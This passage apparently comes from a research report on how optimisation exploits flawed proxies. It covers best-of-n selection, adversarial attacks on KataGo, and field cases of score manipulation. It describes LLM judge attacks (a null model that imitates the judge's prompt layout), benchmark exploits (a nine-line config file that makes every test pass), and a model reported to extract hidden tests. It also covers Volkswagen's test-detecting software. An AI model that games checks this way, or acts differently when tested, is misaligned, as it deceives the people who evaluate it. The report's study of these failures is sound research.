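| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Ordinary answers have an average quality of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare answers. Best-of-8 selection with this proxy raises the average quality to 0.68, but best-of-100 selection lowers it to 0.29. With thousands of candidates it approaches 0.10, because selection nearly always picks the rare answer e. A formula that stands in for retraining gives a similar curve, rising to 0.67 and then falling to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The stand-in for prompting ends at 0.60. It can shift the probabilities only in one fixed way and by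 a limited amount, which helps in this case because it keeps the method away from the rarest answer.

Proxy B overrates the most common answer, and the limit does not help in this case. Selecting the higher-scoring of just two answers cuts the average quality to 0.18, and the prompting formula reduces it to 0.04.

Proxy B's fault is also easier for a tester to find than proxy A's. Over ordinary answers, the correlation with true quality is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B, so a modest random sample would reveal B's fault but make A look excellent. Testing on typical cases is therefore a reasonable defence against errors that a small amount of optimisation can reach, but a weak one against errors that only a long search finds.

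Wahi gives a simple limit for proxies with bounded errors. If the difference between proxy and target varies by at most M over all possible answers, optimisation with a KL divergence of K can change the average difference by at most M × √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of a tenth of M. For best-of-100 selection, the limit is useless because it exceeds M, and the average cannot change by more than M anyway. Counting the words changed in a prompt does not help either, because one new line can alter a model's answers more than a page of additions.

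The example is an exact calculation with invented numbers. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models and does not claim that any of the three methods is generally the safest. A prompt has a practical advantage because people can read it and restore an earlier version, but a harmless-looking instruction can still have effects that a reader would not predict. A prompt also applies to every later task, so one shortcut in it can affect thousands of answers.

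### Do capable agents have to search for exceptions?

In all these experiments, a procedure searches for whatever a separate grader rates highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this kind of design causes the problem. An agent built to maximise a grader's output has a reason to find the grader's mistakes, because an overrated plan serves its purpose as well as a good one. An agent that cares about the outcome itself has no such reason. In the vocabulary test, a leaked list is useful to a pupil who wants marks but not to one who wants to read French novels, even if she tests herself with word lists every evening.

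Others reply that any strong planner depends on evaluations, even if they are only its own. It has to estimate how good each plan would be, and some estimates will be too high. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to choose an overrated one. If the pupil who loves French compares a thousand language courses by their brochures, she may well choose the one with the most misleading brochure, although she has no wish to be misled. Best-of-n selection supports this reply. It only picks the candidate with the highest score and has no motives, yet it lowered the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

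A defender of Turner's view can answer that the pupil could look at ten brochures instead of a thousand, ask former students, and distrust offers that seem too good. She also wants these checks to work, whereas an agent that maximises a grader's output benefits when they fail. The critic can reply that each check is another evaluation with its own errors, so a wide enough search will find a plan that passes all of them.

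The disagreement is therefore partly about how much searching a capable agent needs to do. Under Wahi's proxy A, comparing eight answers more than doubles the quality, and comparing a hundred removes the gain. An agent that draws a few plans from experience and checks them may stay in the range where selection helps, while one that compares every plan it can imagine will not. Turner seems right that a motive to exploit errors makes the problem worse, because an agent with that motive works against every correction, but selection still has an effect without the motive. We cannot tell from these experiments how large that effect would be, since all of them maximise a proxy or a penalised version of it.

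### Checking candidates or training against the check

The amount of search also matters when developers decide how to use a detector for faulty systems. They can train systems without the detector and discard those that fail, which puts far less optimisation pressure on the detector than making a pass part of the training reward.

Suppose that 20% of the systems a developer produces are sound, and that the detector passes 90% of sound systems and 5% of faulty ones. Then 18% of all systems are sound and pass, and 4% are faulty and pass, so a system that passes has an 18/22, or 82%, probability of being sound. The developer has to build four or five systems on average to get one that passes. Selecting a system this way gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.22), or 1.5 nats, about the same as best-of-11 selection. If the systems are independent, the first one to pass has an 82% probability of being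 sound, however many failed before it.

Training against the detector instead adjusts the system over many steps to make it more likely to pass. This may remove the fault, or it may remove only the signs the detector relies on. If every faulty system learned to pass without becoming sound, a pass would provide no information and the probability would return to about 20%. The developer could not have predicted this from the 5% error rate, because that rate is a correlation observed in systems that had never been trained against the detector.

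Developers who change their training method after each failure and try again are also searching against the detector, only with dozens of attempts instead of many thousands of small adjustments. Wahi makes a similar point about test data that developers keep from the optimiser. Even a summary result reveals information about the data if developers repeatedly use it to decide which version to keep or when to stop, and they then need a final test set that has played no part in those decisions.

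## Game-playing and control agents against ordinary and adversarial opponents

A program's record against ordinary opponents is a proxy for how hard it is to beat. The target is its record against an opponent built to beat it. In a game, researchers can measure both by counting wins, so they don't need human judges or a second reward model to measure the target. The rules also define much of the threat model, because they limit the adversary to legal moves.

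### Exploitability and best response

The *best response* to a strategy is the opposing strategy that does best against it. *Exploitability* is how much worse a player does against its best response than it would if both sides played perfectly. If v(π, σ) is the average result of strategy π against opponent σ, and v* is the average result under perfect play, then

exploitability(π) = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ).

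Where the two seats differ, as in Go, where Black moves first, the figure is an average over both.

Suppose the regulars at a rock-paper-scissors club play scissors 40% of the time, and rock and paper 30% each. A newcomer who always plays rock wins 40% of his games against them and loses 30%, which puts him at the top of the club's rankings. A player who picks each move with equal probability breaks even on average. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the newcomer every time, while no opponent can average better than break-even against the random player. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the newcomer's exploitability, meaning the highest average score an opponent can get against him, is 1, and the random player's is 0.

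An exact best response requires a calculation over the whole game, which is impossible for Go with its roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent to beat the player under test, using ordinary reinforcement learning. They freeze the player, so that its moves become part of the opponent's environment. The trained opponent is an *approximate best response*, and its winnings set a lower limit on exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, this method found 99% of the known exploitability of a player that acts at random, but only 69% for a player that always calls. An older method with a hand-written poker rule found 65% for the random player and 99% for the player that always calls.

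Timbers and colleagues also used Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation, to show how head-to-head results can mislead. An agent trained for 100,000 games lost 0.72 chips per game to a nearly perfect player. The best possible opponent against that agent would win 2.39 chips per game, slightly more than the 2.37 that the best possible opponent would win against a player who acts at random.

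Exploitability can also mislead. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much training an opponent needs before it can win, which this report calls the search budget.

### An adversary trained against KataGo

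In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

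There were reasons to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Other researchers had argued that results in games like Go become more consistent as skill rises, so a player who beats a champion will also beat the players the champion beats.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary as follows.

1. They froze KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.
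2. They started the adversary's network from random weights and had it play against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from both sides would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
3. In its tree search, the adversary used its own network to choose moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. A beginner almost never beats KataGo, so they began with an early, weak version. They switched to later versions, and then to more search, as the adversary's win rate rose.

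The first adversary exploited the rule that play stops when both sides pass. KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

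Repeating the attack on the corrected program produced a different strategy. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Amateurs beat both adversaries at Go. The cyclic adversary still beats a program that beats professionals, so it clearly wins by exploiting a specific weakness and not by general strength.

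KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning predicts the winner fairly well when it plays against itself, but in games it loses to the cyclic adversary, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

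### More search, and a human attacker

More search helps KataGo against the cyclic adversary, but only slowly. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million, and 72% at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search probably helps so little because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misevaluates rings, search reveals the danger only when it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

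One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to play its strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that people outside the research team ran on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary itself won less often against other superhuman programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

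Finding the cyclic strategy took 2,223 GPU-days of computation. Once the games were available, a skilled player could learn to repeat it by studying them. The difficulty of finding such a strategy therefore protects a system only until someone finds one and publishes it.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced a mild form of adversarial training by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. After further training against that version, however, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

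*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions and tried two other defences. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries. Rows with different numbers of visits cannot be compared directly, because more search makes the defended program harder to beat.

| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
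|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

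The first defence was KataGo's own training on selected positions. The December 2023 version had received over twice as much of this training as the May version, but a cyclic adversary still won most games against it at 4,096 visits. Another adversary exploited a new weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, the developer added examples of both attacks to the training games. A further adversary, which used larger and more oblong rings, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not test later versions, so their results don't show how well those would resist a new attack.

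For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. But the adversary from the ninth and last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits.

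The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule could fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans, but even with twice as many it lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. The original adversary, which had never played against such a program, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

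These defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary in the table had almost no success at 4,096 visits, whereas the original one had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at that level. Defending against any fixed attack was also easy. But the defences did not generalise. Each defended program stayed vulnerable to a slightly different ring, whereas people can easily teach a novice to avoid the cyclic trap in all its forms.

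Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program. The obstacle is computation, since the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search called MADRID that takes less computation and needs neither gradients nor a trained opponent. It looks for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. Such a search could supply more training examples, though finding these situations is easier than forcing the agent into them.

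### Failures without an opponent

A robot or a car can also meet a situation in which it fails, even if nobody created that situation on purpose. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random and directed testing on two simulated control tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting posture and failed if the body fell.

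The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 in the agent's training. A directed search is also difficult, because a program needs examples of falls to learn what causes them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to train a network to predict the probability of failure from each starting situation. The test then drew many starting situations from the ordinary distribution P and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

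For the typical driving agent, this search needed 5 episodes on average to find a crash, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the typical humanoid agent, it needed 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The median ratio of random-testing episodes to search episodes across five agents was 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The saving in hours was smaller when the time to train the predictor was included, at 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid.

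This method is best-of-n selection with predicted risk as the score. As shown earlier, such selection can raise the failure rate at most n-fold, so a ratio of 3,100 requires at least 3,100 candidate situations for every episode run. That is practical because drawing a situation takes very little computation compared with running the agent. Since the candidates are drawn from ordinary use, every failure found could have occurred there, unlike failures on altered photographs that no camera would produce.

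Better testing also helps a developer choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had no failures by the end of random testing, so these could not be ranked. Using the predictor to guide testing, they chose a version more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This was true in both tasks, but it is not always true. An adversary that beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, and Wang and colleagues said this suggested that different stages of training have their own weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting each agent from the situations in which it had failed during training. This often did much better than random testing, but it missed the failures of one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all those situations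 and still fell in others.

### Does ordinary strength predict exploitability?

Two agents that win about equally often against each other can differ greatly in how often a trained opponent beats them. *Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players cannot see each other's hands. Its 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network and no search. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built an agent that also samples possible hands for its opponent and tests its plans against them. With 64 samples, and treating every available card as equally likely to be in its opponent's deck, it won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, so they appeared equally strong. Rubin then trained a best-response learner against each agent, with the search agent using 16 samples. The learner won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against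 the search agent.

The search agent that the learner attacked may have been stronger than the version that only matched ByteRL. The attacked version used fewer samples, but it knew which cards were in its opponent's deck. In another of Rubin's tests, knowing the deck raised the agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%. Rubin also ran only one attack per agent. Search may have made the agent harder to learn against without making it much safer, as happened with image defences that only obstructed gradients. Still, 28 points is a large difference, and search also made KataGo harder to exploit.

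In ordinary games, Rubin's agent improved as it drew more samples, up to about 32. But the learner won more often against the 64-sample version (69.3%) than against the 16-sample version. This suggests that the stronger version was easier to exploit, but there was only one attack on each, so the difference may be due to chance. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also examines how exploitable trained fighting-game agents are separately from how well they perform against each other.

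*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports strong evidence that an agent plays well against ordinary opponents in Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent was first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ranking, and beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Someone who plays 256 games against the same opponent has time to look for weaknesses, so these games are a harder test than games against randomly sampled players. They still don't put a useful limit on how exploitable the agent is. Strong players had also used KataGo for years before a trained adversary found the cyclic attack.

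### Beyond games

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than people, the adversary has few legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit. If robustness is difficult even there, it will probably be more difficult in open-ended work. This inference is reasonable, but Go programs may also be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Losing one large group can decide a game, whereas many errors in ordinary work are small or reversible. Go programs also train against copies of themselves, which exposes them to less variety than a system trained on varied human examples.

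Exploitability also has no direct equivalent in many open-ended tasks. A program that drafts contracts has no opponent with exactly opposite interests and no score under perfect play. A driving simulator records collisions, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is a mistake. Testers of an open-ended task therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before they search for one, and their results depend partly on that decision. A developer cannot use the win rates against KataGo to estimate how often a contract program would fail under attack.

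KataGo's attackers also had an exact copy of a program that never changed, and could play as many practice games against it as their computing resources allowed. A service that limits queries or changes every week would be harder to attack. But keeping the code secret is weak protection on its own, because people have beaten FineArt, a Go program whose code is not public, using the cyclic strategy learned from games against KataGo.

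## Field evidence: benchmarks, eligibility rules and official tests under strategic behaviour

Researchers trained the adversaries that beat KataGo in order to test it. Outside the laboratory, people try to raise scores for their own benefit, as when a company wants its model to top a ranking or a family wants to qualify for aid. These cases show how much effort people put into finding exceptions in practice, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because a recession or a new product can also change what a score means. An investigator therefore has to show that the subjects were responding to the measure.

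### A ranking that agreed with human votes

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chatbots. A model answers 805 instructions, and a language model acting as judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The benchmark is meant to approximate human preference, and the best public measure of human preference was Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

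The judge favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's existing decisions:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).

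The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The length term depends on how much longer the answer is than the baseline's. Setting this term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the baseline model scored 41.9% when its answers were concise and 51.6% when they were detailed. The correction needed no new answers or judgements.

It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. If d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, the rank correlation for n models is

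1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

For 38 models, a value of 0.98 means that the two positions typically differ by about two places.

Several open models with long answers fell eight places after the correction, while many proprietary models with shorter answers rose. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the length bias. But training on ordinary preference data can also lengthen answers, so the change in ranking does not establish that developers targeted the benchmark.

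### One reply to every question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. They assumed a cheater who can query the judge but cannot read its weights or see the test questions. Replies containing self-praise or an instruction to choose them had win rates below 1%.

The null model did much better with a reply that copied the fixed layout in which the judge receives each question and its two answers. The reply contained a fake question with two empty answers. The judge apparently compared these instead of the real ones and, since they were identical, tended to choose whichever came first. This gave the null model a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%.

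The researchers then added a string of characters to the front of the reply and improved the string by random search, keeping changes that made the judge's verdicts more favourable on ten public instructions from another data set. The win rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the ranking. Versions of this trick also outscored the best verified models on two other benchmarks, though on one the margin was only 83.0 to 82.6.

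This is compatible with a correlation of 0.98 because that correlation comes from 38 models that developers had built to answer questions. Among these models, answers that the judge rates highly usually get high ratings from people too. If the null model, which is useless, were added at the top of the judge's ranking and the bottom of the human one, the rank correlation across all 39 models would still be about 0.83.

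A reply that ignores the question cannot win on quality, so its high score clearly came from confusing the judge. The experiment does not show that any company has cheated in this way. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The same text may not confuse a newer judge, but a cheater could repeat the search against that one.

The correction for length made the attack stronger. Before the random search, the null model's raw win rate was 59.5%, and the correction raised it to 76.8% because the reply was short. Dubois and colleagues had anticipated a related trick, in which a cheater cuts bad answers to a few characters and leaves good ones at normal length. The regression attributes the losses to length and removes them. When they tried this on answers from GPT-4, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2% and made almost no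 difference to models that did not use the trick.

### Agents that find their own shortcuts

Some benchmarks give a model a task on a computer, such as repairing a program, and automatically check whether it has succeeded. The model may find a way to pass the check without doing the work. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official repair from the project's history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

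METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, met the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It marks a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

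The measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs. It is 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of these three figures is a good measure of ability, and METR calls none of them robust. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underrate it. Counting the run as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead concluded from the general trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though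 METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR bases its finding that the model cheated on the model's actions in individual runs, which are more direct evidence than an unusual score. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not apply to other tests or to ordinary use.

### How many tasks can an agent pass without solving them?

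*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. Three leading models received each task with instructions to look for shortcuts, but could not see the checking code. They found shortcuts in 409 tasks (22%).

A language model classified each passing run as an honest solution or a shortcut. The auditors examined the first 49 environments with a reported shortcut and found no false alarms. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of the 409 could be false alarms, or more if the first 49 were unusual. The audit could also have missed shortcuts, since it counts only those that these three models found.

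Wang and colleagues gave the attacker more information. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack's exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

SWE-bench Verified tests a code repair in an environment that the agent's submission can change, and the testing program automatically loads a certain configuration file if it finds one there. A nine-line exploit adds such a file, which changes the result of every test to a pass.

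These audits asked agents to find shortcuts, so they measure what is possible, not how often models cheat unprompted. The gap between 22% and nearly 100% is probably due at least partly to how much the attacker knew. A developer who wants to inflate a score can read a public benchmark's code, so the higher figure is more relevant to a company's own published results.

BenchJack also tested repairs. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, after which nearly all the original exploits failed. But BenchJack found new exploits when it searched again, and the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

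The benchmarks that stayed secure had features such as strict separation between the agent and the check. Wang and colleagues think a benchmark needs a new design if the two share an environment. The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit within its budget. A different attacker might still succeed, as happened with image defences and Go programs.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study similar problems involving people under the name *strategic classification*. A designer chooses a decision rule, and people who know the rule change their behaviour if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The designer tries to choose the rule that leads to the best decisions after people have responded.

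Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 600, and every applicant can easily add 30 points by moving money between accounts. The lender can require 630 instead and accept the same people as before. If only half of the applicants know the trick, this correction fails, because a score of 630 may belong to someone whose true score is 630 or 600, and no threshold separates them. Manipulation therefore does the most damage when some people find it easier than others.

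Differences in people's willingness to manipulate can occasionally help the designer. If an aid office makes applicants queue for hours, people with well-paid work give up more income by coming, so those who come are more likely to be poor.

Many companies keep their rules secret and refit them when predictions get worse. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a case in which refitting fails. Decisions depend on three behaviours, and a random half of the people find manipulation ten times easier than the rest. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Each refit suits behaviour under the previous rule, but people then respond to the new one. After a thousand rounds of refitting, the error still alternates between about 1,100 and 8,400.

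The researchers also fitted a rule that accounts for people's responses from the start. Its error on the original data is 7.27, much worse than the ordinary regression's, but its error in use is only 6.86. They chose the settings to show how large the effect can be, and in other cases refitting does settle on a stable rule.

### Phone use and payments in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test whether this works in practice. An app recorded how participants used their phones, much as digital lenders' apps in Kenya do to calculate credit scores. The experiment had three kinds of week, which the researchers assigned at random after participants had completed a first week without incentives.

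In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment regardless of their behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Later in the study, it offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a formula classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn.

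The payments for single behaviours showed how easily people could change each one. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ actions costs a person ½ × c × Δ², so that each additional action is harder than the one before. If the rule pays w per action, the person gains most when

Δ = w / c.

The estimated c for sending texts was 0.035, so paying one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. The table gives the same calculation for the other behaviours in the two income rules, along with how many cents each rule added or subtracted per action. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and the robust rule also allowed for manipulation.

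| Behaviour | Extra actions per week for one cent each | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 27 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 2 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters but kept most of the weight on calls, which were harder to manipulate. Patterns such as average call length were far harder still to change. In control weeks, the robust rule for income was expected to predict almost as well as the standard one, with a typical error of $3.58 compared with $3.57.

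Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of robust rules by only 9.3%. The robust method therefore avoided about 59% of that loss. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. An earlier version of the paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, but "robust" is more accurate because disclosure still reduced the method's performance.

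Random assignment makes it possible to attribute these differences to the incentives and to disclosure. A holiday or a price cut by a phone company would have affected participants under both types of rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that participants had to accept each week's challenge before they could see it, so their decision could not depend on which rule they would face. However, some participants later failed to upload their data, and the analysis leaves out those weeks.

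Secrecy seems to have protected the rules fairly well in this experiment. Among participants who saw only the offer, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 26% among those who saw the formula. Most individual estimates were imprecise, but people apparently could not guess which patterns of phone use the app associated with high earners.

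In the experiment, the behaviours in the researchers' regression explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and participants could earn at most about $10 a week. Lenders may have better predictors, and their customers may have more to gain from studying the rule. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that designers can anticipate manipulation than as a guide to how much manipulation a bank should expect.

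### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Colombia used a household survey to calculate a poverty score, and families below a fixed threshold qualified for subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that the number of families at each score initially changed smoothly across the threshold. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, many more families scored just below the threshold than just above it.

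The timing and place of this jump point to manipulation. An economic crisis would lower scores across a wide range rather than move families from just above the threshold to just below it. The jump was also larger in towns with closely contested mayoral elections, which suggests that some politicians used the benefits to win votes. Families may also have contributed. According to the 2020 paper by Björkegren and colleagues, Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and borrowing children. According to the same paper, the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

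An experiment in Indonesia found a much smaller effect. In randomly selected provinces, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census that it used to identify poor households. In a later survey, people in those provinces reported 16% fewer such televisions, presumably to appear poorer. Here too, the random selection means that the difference can be attributed to the question. Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues, who ran the experiment, found no fall in television sales, and the underreporting later faded. Because people had misreported their televisions rather than bought fewer, a government could limit the problem by checking some of the answers in person.

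In Colombia, officials knew the formula and could alter the survey answers that determined the score, whereas households in Indonesia could only guess how much a television counted. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the countries and programmes differed in many other ways.

### Diesel cars that detected the test

Until 2015, regulators in the United States and Europe measured a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests. In a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and published the measurements in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to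 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

The Volkswagens' high emissions on the road could have had causes other than cheating. Real driving includes hills and hard acceleration that the laboratory test leaves out, and many honest manufacturers' cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The BMW's results made driving conditions a less likely explanation, because they showed that a diesel car could stay near the limit on similar roads. A fault in the two Volkswagens was still possible, and the company at first blamed technical problems.

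The decisive evidence was software that could detect an official test. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars had it, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for new models. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

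Laboratory results had been a reasonable guide to emissions on the road as long as a car's controls worked the same way in both settings. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because it detected the test every time. The road tests worked because they measured road emissions more directly and in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. From 2017, the European Union required road tests for new types of car. Traffic and weather make these tests less predictable, much as secret random bases do for primality tests. A manufacturer can still design a car for the range of conditions that the rules allow.

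### What attackers do to deployed detectors

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues compared the attackers that researchers usually assume with those that companies face. One case study examined a commercial detector that used machine learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, by their appearance. The pages that caused the detector trouble relied on simple methods, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and showed little sign of gradient-based attacks.

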